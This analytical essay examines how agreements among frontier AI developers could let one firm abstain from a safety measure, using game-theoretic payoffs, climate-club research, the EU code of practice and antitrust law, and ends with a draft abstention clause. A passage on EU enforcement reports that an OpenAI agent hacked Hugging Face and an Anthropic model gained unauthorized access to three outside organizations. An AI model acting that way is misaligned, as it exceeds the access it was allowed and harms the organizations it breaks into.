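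An agreement could do the most good in the middle range, but one firm cannot secure that benefit by slowing down first. In an example with a danger level of 0.9, the leading firm earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing until its rival catches up. Slowing reduces its payoff by only about 1.5%, but that is enough for it to prefer racing.

A threat can sustain the slowdown in this range. Each firm holds back as long as the other does, and if either departs, both race from then on. This creates a problem for constructive abstention that doesn't arise under the European rule. If five developers promise to keep waiting whatever F does, they give up the threat that might have kept F in. If they reserve the right to resume racing when F abstains, they keep the threat, but F keeps its de facto veto.

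Secrecy weakens the threat further. If rivals see a firm's progress only when it releases a model, a firm that secretly races for a period *L* builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before they can react. With *g* = 0.5 and a delay of six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed development. In part of the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find that the slowdown survives only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

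How much safety is left after one abstention also depends on how each model combines the developers' risks. The six-developer game adds up contributions, so everyone loses 1 when F abstains. Gan averages the danger across developers. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm. If F is the leader and abstains from a limit on pace, the others don't reduce the risk by waiting. If F is well behind, its abstention does no harm until it catches up. In the slowdown that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the lagging firm even races to close the gap while the leader holds back. Letting a developer abstain would fit that pattern only if it lags, and only until it reaches the frontier.

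Experiments with people give some reason to expect the other developers to react. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players based their choice between safe and unsafe development partly on their opponent's last move and partly on their position in the race. A developer that waits while F pulls ahead has both reasons to stop waiting. Players in an experiment risk far less than a company does, but a related model by Domingos and Han gives a similar result. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) summarizes the most common strategy at three levels of maximum risk. At 10%, players always develop unsafely. At 60% they start unsafely and at 90% they start safely, but in both cases they then copy their opponent. An open refusal by one developer could therefore spread even when everyone regards the risk as high.

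### Honest refusers and dishonest signers

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues studied a system that treats refusers much as constructive abstention does. Two developers race for a prize, and each can promise beforehand to follow safety precautions. A developer that refuses may develop unsafely without penalty, but one that breaks its promise faces a sanction that slows it down. Han and colleagues assumed that developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns most, and calculated which strategies would become common.

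The answer depends on how likely cutting corners is to cause a disaster. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, it is better for the group when this risk is below about 33%. Above that, safe development is better for the group, but developers left to themselves mostly choose the unsafe option until the risk reaches about 78%. In this middle range, allowing voluntary commitments made unsafe behaviour less common than punishment alone did. When the risk was low, honest refusers became the most common type and the group benefited from their speed, whereas punishing all unsafe development held back useful work. F may object to a measure because it thinks the danger is small, and leaving honest refusers unpunished limits the damage if F is right.

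The commitments work in the middle range because the most successful developers keep their promise only when their partner has made it too. They develop unsafely when the other side refuses, so refusing gains a developer no advantage over them. Two developers can easily arrange this, but in a group of six where only F refuses, A cannot keep its promise to B through E while racing F, because it has only one training schedule. Han and colleagues left commitments among larger groups to future work.

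They also found that when sanctions are inefficient, some developers sign and then cheat. F's open abstention at least lets the others see that it is not complying and plan accordingly. An abstention clause could therefore improve a commitment even though fewer developers sign, because some that would have signed without intending to comply would abstain openly instead.

The freedom to leave after signing has a different effect. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025), two players can agree to cooperate and then choose whether to cooperate, cheat or exit. The exit option made players more willing to accept the commitment, but once making a commitment meant even a small deduction from a player's payoff, almost nobody cooperated and most players left. One player's exit ends the interaction for both, so it resembles a veto more than an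 abstention.

Song and Han then added a reward for keeping the commitment. When only players who cooperated received it, a moderate reward was enough to make cooperation widespread. When players who exited could also collect it, some signed up, took the reward and left. This looser rule could still produce more total value if exiting was very worthwhile and the budget for rewards was small. For AI developers, the closest equivalent to the looser rule would be an association that shares incident reports with every signatory, even signatories that have since abstained from the measures the reports are meant to support.

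## Setting the price of abstaining

A charge for abstaining can separate honest objectors from pretenders only if the drafter sets it at the right level. Call this price *t*, whether F pays it in money or in some other way, and measure it in the same units as the payoffs in the six-developer game. If the other five comply, F chooses between:

payoff for joining = 6 − F's cost

payoff for abstaining = 5 − *t*

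If F's true cost is 4, joining gives it a payoff of 2, so it joins once *t* is above 3. If its true cost is 8, joining gives it −2, so it keeps abstaining until *t* reaches 7. If F could also veto the measure for a payoff of 0, then with a cost of 8 it would do so once *t* passed 5.

| Price | F's cost is 4 | F's cost is 8 and it has no veto | F's cost is 8 and it has a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains |
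| 3 to 5 | Joins | Abstains | Abstains |
| 5 to 7 | Joins | Abstains | Blocks |
| Above 7 | Joins | Joins at a loss | Blocks |

The usable price range is therefore 3 to 5 if F has a veto and 3 to 7 if it doesn't. At a price of 4, each of the other five gets 2 if F was pretending, because F joins, and 1 if F was honest. Unanimity would give them 2 if F was pretending and 0 if it was honest, and free abstention would give them 1 either way, so they never do worse with the priced clause. A to E also stay in at this price, because abstaining would save each only 3.

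With a veto, the range of workable prices is 2 units wide, which is also what each ordinary developer gains when all six comply. The lower limit is an ordinary developer's cost minus the benefit of its own compliance (4 − 1), and the upper limit is what F receives from the other five (5). The gap is therefore 5 − (4 − 1), or 6 − 4, which is an ordinary developer's benefit from full compliance minus its cost. If full compliance is barely worthwhile for an ordinary developer, hardly any price will work.

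Rivalry raises the whole range. If an abstainer takes 1 unit of business from each of five compliers, F gets 10 − *t* by staying out, and the range becomes 8 to 10 with a veto and 8 to 12 without one. A price high enough for an audit scheme could be far too low for a limit on pace.

AI developers mostly have no veto, so the wider range applies to them. But they can avoid the price by walking away, unless it also applies to non-signatories. F will declare its abstention at a price of 4 only if staying away without declaring would cost it at least as much. A declared abstainer also gives up something by promising not to obstruct, so a drafter should set its price somewhat lower than the price for a company that stays away.

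These numbers don't appear in a developer's accounts, so the drafter will probably get the price wrong. If it is too low, ordinary developers leave and the commitment collapses. If it is too high and F has no veto, an honest F joins at a loss of 2, and the six developers together get 8 instead of 10, a much smaller loss than a collapse. If it is too high and F has a veto, everyone is also left with nothing. The EU's lenient terms under Article 41(2) avoid that risk.

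The group's total also depends on where the price goes. If an honest F pays 4 to the other five, the total stays at 10. If F spends 4 on paperwork that helps nobody, the total falls to 6, below the 8 it would have been if F had complied.

### Reasons, equivalent measures and inspections

The mildest price is having to publish reasons for abstaining. The others can then respond. If F says the tests are useless, for example, the testers can show what they found. A weak explanation may also embarrass F in front of its customers and staff. But a developer that is only pretending to object can write as good a statement as an honest one, and few companies would accept a burdensome measure just to avoid writing it. The requirement is better combined with another price.

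A stronger condition would require F to achieve the same result in another way. Suppose an alternative costs F 5 and benefits everyone as much as the original measure would. If F is honest, the original would cost it 8, and using the alternative gives it 6 − 5 = 1. The other five get 2 each, so the total is 11, more than if F complied or abstained. An ordinary developer would choose the original because it costs less, and the others would lose nothing if it chose the alternative, so the participants would no longer need to know whether F's objection was sincere.

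Somebody has to judge whether the alternative is equivalent. This is feasible for a security measure or a testing method but much harder for a waiting period, because extra tests don't cancel the two-month lead that F gains by training while the others wait.

F could also admit outside inspectors while it continues at full speed. This condition is hardest on a developer with something to hide, and it yields information that everyone can use. It would also shorten the time in which F could secretly pull ahead. But inspectors see trade secrets, so F would reasonably refuse any who worked for its rivals. A developer that already hosts outside evaluators, as Anthropic does, would take on almost no extra burden, so inspection alone would not persuade it to join a demanding measure.

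### Withholding safety information

Participants could exclude F from the safety information they share. This would make the benefit of joining excludable, but it would also make F more likely to have an accident. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that developers should share reports of incidents and near misses to prevent repeated mistakes, and share safety methods to raise the minimum level of safety across the industry. Withholding these from F would make safety worse at the one developer that has already declined the common measure.

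The objection can be put in the game's terms. Suppose the five keep a warning from F. Each of them gains 1 if F gives in and joins, and loses *d* in added risk if F stays out and remains ignorant. If F gives in with probability *q*, withholding the warning pays only if:

*q* > *d* ÷ (1 + *d*)

The probability that F gives in must exceed 50% when *d* is 1 and 90% when *d* is 9. For a flaw that could cause a catastrophe, *d* could be hundreds of times the gain from one more participant, and the calculation still leaves out harm to the public. F may also not believe the threat.

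The objection is therefore right about warnings, and participants should send them to both abstainers and non-signatories. Other benefits are less dangerous to withhold. F could lose its seat on the committee that writes the next set of tests, or the right to advertise itself as a participant. Pooled computing power for safety work, which Felstead also lists, falls in between, because a small developer without it might test less. In the earlier calculation, a pretender would join only if outsiders missed 60% of the total benefit. Once everyone receives the warnings, the benefits that participants can still withhold may well be worth less than that.

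A drafter could instead require F to share information. Gan finds that if every developer published its capability findings at once, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. A pace limit could require any developer that abstains to disclose its findings to the participants, which would reduce its lead. But Gan's result depends on everyone publishing everything immediately, and Gan notes that published findings also reach foreign rivals. Publishing could also make dangerous capabilities easier to copy.

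### Insurance and public contracts

An insurer can refuse to cover a company, or cover it only if it follows certain safety practices. Unlike a fixed charge, a premium can vary with the risk. If F thinks the sixty-day wait is useless and can convince an insurer that F's models are just as safe without it, F should pay little for abstaining.

Trout doubts that the market will produce this by itself for frontier AI, because insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. He proposes that governments make such cover compulsory and design the mandate to encourage a specialized insurer for the few leading developers, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover itself, since F could otherwise write its own terms. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although it did not fund the research,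 and acknowledges that critics have found insurers underpricing risk to win customers and encouraging superficial compliance. Another problem here is that if A to E owned the mutual, they would be deciding whether their competitor F could get insurance.

Governments could also buy AI services only from participants. They wouldn't have to regulate anyone else, but how much F would lose by abstaining would depend on how much it sells to them. If public contracts are worth 1 to F, the threat of losing them won't make it join, but if they are worth 20, F will join even if joining costs it 8. A government that relies on F's models for defence may be unwilling to stop buying them.

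### Climate clubs and the Montreal Protocol

Economists have studied trade penalties for outsiders more closely than any of these. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) models an agreement whose members set a minimum price on carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The model divides the world into 15 regions, each of which joins only if it gains by joining. Nordhaus combined four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from 0 to 10%.

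With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5% tariff captured nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring every region in. With medium tariffs, the average carbon price paid worldwide was lower under the $100 target than under the $50 one. Most regions preferred the tariff to such expensive emissions cuts, and once few members remained, their tariffs cost outsiders little.

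In an example with a $25 carbon price, the United States decides whether to join the other high-income countries. It is $8.2 billion a year better off outside if there is no tariff, but a 4% tariff makes it $44.1 billion better off inside. Only $15.6 billion of this $52.3 billion change comes from tariffs on American exports. The other $36.7 billion comes from the gains the United States would make as a member by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders.

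Club members therefore profit from imposing the penalty, which makes the threat credible. AI developers that shut F out of a testing scheme would gain nothing comparable, except perhaps some of F's customers.

The tariff also sorted regions roughly as the price does in the six-developer game. South Africa, whose production is especially carbon-intensive, joined in 45% of the cases with a tariff, compared with 83% for the European Union. But the penalties hurt some regions that had good reason to stay out. In 12% of outcomes, a region was worse off than if there had been no club.

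Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation. A government that penalizes a foreign AI developer cannot assume that the developer's home government won't retaliate. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a digital law other than the AI Act, Donald Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

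Economists have since proposed a gentler variant with two tiers. Countries in the first tier threaten the others with tariffs, which the others can avoid by adopting a carbon price equal to a fixed fraction of the first tier's average. This is close to constructive abstention with a price, because outsiders can accept lighter terms instead of having to join.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used trade penalties in practice. Article 4 bars members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals, and some products that contain them, with non-members. It exempts a non-member if the members find that it fully complies with the treaty's controls and has submitted data to show this. A country could therefore join, meet the same controls without joining, or lose the trade.

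Nearly every country eventually joined, partly because of the trade rules, but also because manufacturers developed substitutes for the chemicals and, from the early 1990s, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Nordhaus cites Barrett's later review of environmental treaties, which found that very few got countries to invest much more in a global public good than they would have anyway. The few that did used penalties from outside the problem itself, such as trade restrictions.

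Penalties like these work only if the participants control something that outsiders want. States can control access to their markets, and some control the supply of advanced chips. Five AI developers control much less that F needs, unless they also supply its cloud computing.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most complete real example of attaching consequences to staying out of an AI commitment. Independent experts drafted the code, and the EU published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Companies may decline the code, but they must still comply with the AI Act, the law behind it.

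Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. This gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods would, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission also promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

A company that does not sign the code must demonstrate compliance by "other adequate means" and report its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code. It warns that non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Commission will know less about how they comply. A non-signatory may therefore be able to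 reduce these requests by volunteering information. The safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), recognizes that a provider might achieve equal or better safety by alternative means.

A company that declines the code, unlike a constructive abstainer, is not released from the Act and makes no promise about obstruction. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected to legal uncertainties and to measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*.

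Meta could have signed part of the code. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* noted that the Commission had already said signatories could opt out of individual chapters. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. A company that opts out of a chapter loses only that chapter's benefits. Allowing partial opt-outs seems sensible for any commitment with separable parts, because a developer that objects to the copyright rules can still accept the safety rules.

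The Commission's list has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta had still not signed in July 2026, on the eve of enforcement, although it did sign a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content that month, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*.

Most large developers joined and a determined objector stayed out, but this doesn't establish that the Commission set the price of abstaining in the usable range. The Act already obliges all of them to assess and reduce serious risks, so signing only means doing this the code's way instead of the company's own. A small price can be enough when the law already requires most of the work. The same price might attract hardly anyone to a voluntary waiting period with no law behind it.

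### What enforcement has added to the price

The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It prefers to start with technical discussions, according to its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, but it can now demand information and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €3 billion. A company can be fined for breaching the Act, but not merely for declining the code.

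The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have signed the code or complied with its three chapters another way. Boursorama reported in *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) that dozens of companies received requests. The Spanish trade blog TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the questions about copyright and transparency went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published the required summaries of their training data. If so, staying out did bring extra scrutiny, though this account doesn't show how much came from skipping the talks and how much from failing to publish the summaries,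 which is a legal duty.

Signing did not give companies immunity. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the first prominent case, involving two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agent had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent formal requests for information after it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

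This is reasonable enforcement, but it also reduces the disadvantage of abstaining, because it treats companies that sign and those that don't more alike. Limited staffing narrows that difference further. The AI Office had 145 employees in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had pressed the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that it should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. If it follows that advice, the number of questions a company receives will depend more on how capable its models are than on whether it signed.

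### When rivals set the price

The Commission can treat non-signatories differently because it is a public authority. If five developers agreed to treat F differently, that might be an unlawful boycott. The consumers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI and others in September object to an alleged agreement to slow down. With a joint penalty, F would have its own complaint, as a competitor the others had agreed to harm.

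Good intentions are a weak defence in the United States. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, although the guild argued that it was fighting piracy. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Courts do not automatically condemn every joint refusal, but they are most likely to do so when the companies have market power or control something a competitor needs to compete. Five of the six leading developers would struggle to deny that they have market power, and a price high enough to make F join might well involve withholding something F needs to compete.

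US agencies now give competitors less guidance on cooperating. Felstead notes that guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which recognized that such cooperation can benefit consumers, stopped being the agencies' joint position in 2024. Gan cites narrower Justice Department guidance from 2025 on a law that covers research joint ventures and the development of standards. Under that law, courts apply the rule of reason, weighing a qualifying venture's benefits against its harm to competition. That approach could help developers that write a testing standard together, but it gives them little reason to think they may punish a company for declining to use the standard.

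In the EU, a 2023 regulation exempts some joint research from the ban on anticompetitive agreements. For competitors, the exemption generally requires a combined market share of at most 25%, which the leading developers could easily exceed. In its 2023 guidelines, the Commission also looks favourably on standards that every competitor can help write, nobody has to adopt and outsiders can use on fair terms. Participants who penalized F for not adopting a standard, or kept the standard from it, would lose that protection and have to justify the agreement on its merits.

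Felstead proposes clearer guidance and new legislation modelled on existing rules for information sharing and joint research. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, for example, protected US companies from antitrust liability for exchanging information about cyber threats. A similar safe harbour for AI incidents would reduce the legal risk of sharing warnings, including with F. It would not cover a joint decision to deny F insurance or customers unless the legislature said so. A legislature should hesitate before giving a group of market leaders that power over a smaller rival.

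Developers can reduce the risk by leaving the penalty to others. Each participant can normally decide for itself whether to do business with F, as long as it does not coordinate with its rivals. An independent body can certify participants, and customers can decide whether certification matters to them. F can also agree to a condition such as outside inspection, although an agreement between competitors still needs legal review even when all of them like its terms.

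If a government sets the price by law, this avoids most of the boycott problem, because the companies have not agreed to impose it. In the United States they may even lobby for it together, since the courts generally protect joint petitions to the government from antitrust liability. The government can also charge companies that refuse to declare an abstention, which removes the advantage of walking away. But the same companies may lobby for a price that suits them. Established developers would gain from a charge that a new competitor could not afford, so the legislature would have to consider how much F's abstention adds to the danger, not only how much the other five object to it.

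## Writing the abstention clause

The model clause below is an original draft that no developer or government has proposed. Lawyers would need to check it before anyone used it in a real agreement. It follows the structure of the European rule but specifies several things that the rule leaves open.

Developers have no equivalent of the European Union for a decision to commit, so the draft has two layers. In a framework agreement, the six developers accept the abstention clause and a few basic duties. Each safety measure, such as the sixty-day wait, is a separate commitment under the framework. A developer that has signed the framework but declines a measure is an abstainer. A non-signatory to the framework owes the others nothing.

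### Who may abstain, and from what

> Article 1. A party may abstain from any measure in Schedule A, but not from the duties in Schedule B. An abstainer has no vote on how participants carry out the measure but keeps its vote on everything else.

Schedule A should list measures that still do some good when one developer stays out. Schedule B should contain only two commitments, sharing urgent safety warnings and reporting computing power to independent evaluators. If F could abstain from reporting, the others could not tell whether it was keeping its remaining promises.

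The rule on votes stops F from declining the wait and then blocking the choice of testers. F also knows in advance which votes it will lose. Hungary learned only after abstaining that it could not vote on how to spend the profits from frozen Russian assets.

The drafter also has to decide how finely to divide the measures. The White House Accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). If the accord had let companies abstain from each part separately, a company that objected only to the board rules could still have accepted the audits. But if the parts are too small, every developer will accept only the easy ones. A sensible test is whether a part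 works without the rest. Outside audits work without board oversight, so they can be a separate measure. A sixty-day wait for testing achieves little without the tests, so the wait and the tests belong in one measure.

### The declaration

> Article 2. To abstain, a party publishes a declaration within 30 days of the measure's adoption. In the declaration, the party names the measure, gives its reasons and describes what it will do instead. The other parties cannot reject the declaration. A party that neither signs nor declares in time counts as an abstainer.

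The European rule doesn't require an abstainer to give reasons, but this clause should, because the participants may be able to change whatever F objects to. If the reasons involve trade secrets, F can disclose those to the evaluators alone. Nobody should be able to reject F's reasons as weak, since F would then need permission to abstain and might prefer to leave the framework.

A false declaration should count as a breach. If F declares that it will run its own twenty-day tests and then skips them, the others have planned around a safeguard that doesn't exist. The model by Han and colleagues likewise penalizes broken promises but not honest refusals.

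### What an abstainer must not do

> Article 3. While the measure lasts, an abstainer must not:
>
> (a) campaign, or pay others to campaign, for a law or order that would stop participants from carrying out the measure;
>
> (b) promote its products by saying that it does not follow the measure;
>
> (c) if the measure limits the pace of development, develop faster than the plan it lodged before the limit took effect;
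>
> (d) help a participant evade the measure, or withdraw a service to make the measure fail.

The European duty covers any action "likely" to impede the others. A list catches less, but F can know what it is promising.

Under (a), F may not ask a regulator to ban the other five's voluntary wait. It may still criticize the wait in public, answer legislators' questions and oppose a law that would make F wait too. F agreed only to let the others go ahead, so it keeps its say over laws that would bind it, and legislators need to hear from the developer that thinks the measure is a mistake. F must also remain free to report conduct it believes is illegal. F could use this freedom to attack the agreement by complaining to the competition authorities, but a promise to keep quiet about suspected lawbreaking would be worse, and courts would probably not enforce it.

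Lobbying registers would reveal some breaches. In the United States, companies' quarterly reports list the bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took. The framework should therefore require F to publish its written submissions about the measure and its payments to any group that campaigns on it.

The ban on recruiting customers in (b) is narrow. F may sell a better or newer model to anyone, including the participants' customers, but it may not advertise that its customers avoid the sixty-day delay. Such a campaign would turn the participants' restraint into a selling point for F, and in the version of the game with rivalry, losing one unit of business each to F wiped out the five's gains. The participants could learn of a breach because advertisements are public, and a customer that receives a private pitch has a reason to show it to its current supplier when bargaining.

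Part (b) is legally delicate. Felstead lists market allocation, in which competitors divide up customers or territories, among the antitrust concerns about collaboration between developers. A ban on all approaches to the participants' customers would come close to market allocation, and American courts have also been suspicious of agreements between competitors to limit truthful advertising. If the lawyers strike out (b), the clause could instead require F to state in its sales documents that it has abstained, so that customers who care about the measure would at least know.

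The restriction on speeding up in (c) matters only when the others are slowing down. F may develop as fast as it likes if the measure is an audit. Under a limit on pace, F may keep the progress it would have made anyway, but may not speed up to take advantage of the others' wait, because each day that the five wait could then make F's lead larger than it had planned.

F's normal speed is hard to define. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on a single Saturday in September, the heads of the four biggest developers all endorsed slower development, but a general endorsement provides no baseline. A month later, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* described how hard it is to pace the technology at all, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on a method. Holding F to its present computing power would be a severe limit, since OpenAI's roughly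 quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

F could instead give the evaluators a sealed plan before the limit takes effect. Suppose F uses the equivalent of 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips for research and plans to reach 1.6 million within a year. If it reaches 2 million, it has exceeded its plan by a quarter. F has a reason to inflate the plan, so the evaluators should compare the plan with F's past growth and the chips F has already ordered.

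Chip orders and electricity use would reveal a large breach, but not a better training method or an earlier start on using a new model to build the next. The plan should therefore include the dates when F will start using each new model this way, and evaluators inside F should check them. Amodei's principles for legislation, published in November and reviewed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, already include embedded evaluators with employee-like access. The promise in (c) not to speed up also restricts a competitor's output, which is another of Felstead's concerns, so it needs the same legal clearance as the limit itself.

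The reason for (d) is that developers depend on one another's hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. An abstainer that rents chips to a participant could let the participant train a model there out of the testers' sight, or end the lease to punish the participant for waiting. Inspectors with access to rented sites would find the hidden training, and the lease would show whether the owner had a contractual reason to end it.

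Someone also has to rule on complaints, which no court does for the European duty. A panel whose members work for none of the parties could decide within 30 days, and a developer it found in breach would lose the protections of Article 4. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that breaches are easier to observe when there are few developers, but that each separate deal remains costly to set up and verify. This offers some support for a shared arrangement, since six developers making deals in pairs would need fifteen deals.

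### What the participants owe the abstainer

> Article 4. Participants send an abstainer every urgent safety warning they send one another. They impose no joint consequences for abstaining except those in Schedule C. They do not claim that the abstainer has accepted the measure.

Schedule C lists what a developer must do in return for abstaining, such as admitting inspectors. The list is closed, so F owes only what is on it, and the other participants may not add to it later out of annoyance. The European duty to "respect" an abstainer leaves this unclear. Each participant can still criticize F, as F can criticize the measure, and can decide for itself whether to do business with F.

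F itself would notice most breaches of this article, but not a warning that never arrived, so the evaluators should log every warning and compare the log with what F received.

### How many abstentions the agreement can survive

> Article 5. If two or more of the six parties abstain, the measure does not take effect, or ends if it is already in effect.

Among six parties, two abstentions are what a European-style limit of one third would mean.

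In the six-developer game without rivalry, this limit makes the stable coalition of five part of the agreement. Once F has abstained, each of the other five complies and gets a payoff of 1, because a second abstention would leave everyone with 0. F gets 5, so all six developers want to be the one free-rider.

Another stable outcome is that three or more developers abstain and the agreement fails. No developer gains by switching, because at least two others would still abstain and the agreement would still fail. An outcome with exactly two abstentions is not stable, because either abstainer could make the agreement succeed by joining and get 1 instead of 0.

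Other thresholds would change the payoffs as follows:

| Abstentions that sink the agreement | Most developers that can safely abstain | Each complier then gets | Each abstainer then gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | 3 |

Two is the highest threshold at which the compliers still gain something. At four, they would rather let the agreement fail.

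The procedure for declaring matters too. Suppose all six decide secretly and at the same moment, and each abstains with probability *q*. Abstaining pays 5 if none of the other five abstains and 0 otherwise. Complying pays 2 if none of the others abstains and 1 if exactly one does. A developer is indifferent between the two when:

5(1 − *q*)⁵ = 2(1 − *q*)⁵ + 5*q*(1 − *q*)⁴

This gives *q* = 3/8. The agreement then survives only if at most one developer abstains, which happens about 27% of the time. Article 2 makes declarations public so that developers don't have to guess what others will do, but this rewards whoever declares first.

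In *Not It*, McEvoy tested this rush with groups of ten students who could see one another's decisions. In theory, the first to decide should opt out and leave the rest to pay. When joining was expensive and an agreement needed six members, at least half of the players at each of the first four turns opted out, and an agreement formed in 62% of rounds. When joining cost less than half as much and three members were enough, most early players joined, and an agreement formed in 96% of rounds. McEvoy could not tell whether the expensive version failed more often because it needed more members or because players wanted to punish free-riders.

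A later experiment suggests that people resent free-riders. In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) had groups of six vote on how many members an agreement needed before deciding whether to join. The agreement formed 95% of the time when all six contributions were useful and the group required six members, but 47.5% of the time when only three were useful and the group required three. In one version of the three-member game, each member would have earned 13.5 and each free-rider 23.5, while everybody got 10 if the agreement failed. Players who blocked it gave up 3.5 to stop others from doing better. In 18 of the 31 failures, the player responsible had voted for the three-member rule.

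Companies may care less about fairness than students do, but they have a commercial reason to mind when a rival gains. A might therefore cause the agreement to fail after F abstains, even though the basic game predicts that A would comply.

A price of 4 would reduce both problems. Ordinary developers would have no reason to rush, because they would do better by joining, and an F with a true cost of 8 would abstain but end up with 1, the same as each of the five. If abstainers owe the price only when the agreement takes effect, the outcome in which three or more abstain is still possible. A small charge owed in either case would remove it, because each abstainer would then do better to sign, which costs nothing when the agreement fails. Article 2 counts silence as abstention so that nobody can avoid the charge by saying nothing.

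### Counting developers or computing power

Article 5 gives every developer the same weight. The drafter could instead let the agreement fail when the abstainers use at least a third of the parties' combined computing power. Epoch AI has estimated how much five leading developers used in December 2025, measured in H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | Share of the five | Share if Google DeepMind is at the top of its range |
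|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% | 36% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% | 17% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16% | 14% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% | 9% |

On the median estimates, no developer reaches a third alone. But Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind extends to 2,549,000, which would give it a 36% share and let it block the agreement by itself. If the rule counted developers equally, Google DeepMind would need a second abstainer to do that. Under the weighted rule, Meta and SpaceXAI could both abstain without blocking the agreement.

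The parties could argue about the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so counting chips by owner instead of user would give them almost no weight. Including the chips that cloud companies use to run a developer's models could change the estimate for that developer by around 10–25%, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A lease can also change the weights. Moving Colossus 1's roughly 300,000 H100 equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic would raise Anthropic's share in the table from 19% to 24%.

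For outside audits, counting the parties is simpler and good enough, because each audit is useful whatever the other developers do. Size matters more for a limit on pace, which achieves little without the leading developer. A weighted threshold would release the others from waiting if that developer abstained, but computing power is only a rough guide to who is most advanced. A drafter who wants weights without giving one company a veto could copy the EU and let the agreement fail only if the abstainers make up at least a third of the parties and use at least a third of the computing power. Google DeepMind, even with 36% of the computing power, could not then end the agreement by abstaining alone, but the other four might have to wait while the largest developer did not.

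### "If enough join" instead of "only if all join"

Most environmental treaties count the countries that join rather than those that abstain, and take effect once enough have joined. Among six developers who must all choose, "fails if two abstain" and "takes effect if five join" mean the same thing, but the two rules can differ when a party says nothing. A country that stays silent about a treaty has not joined it, whereas new World Health Organization regulations bind every member that does not explicitly reject them, as McEvoy notes.

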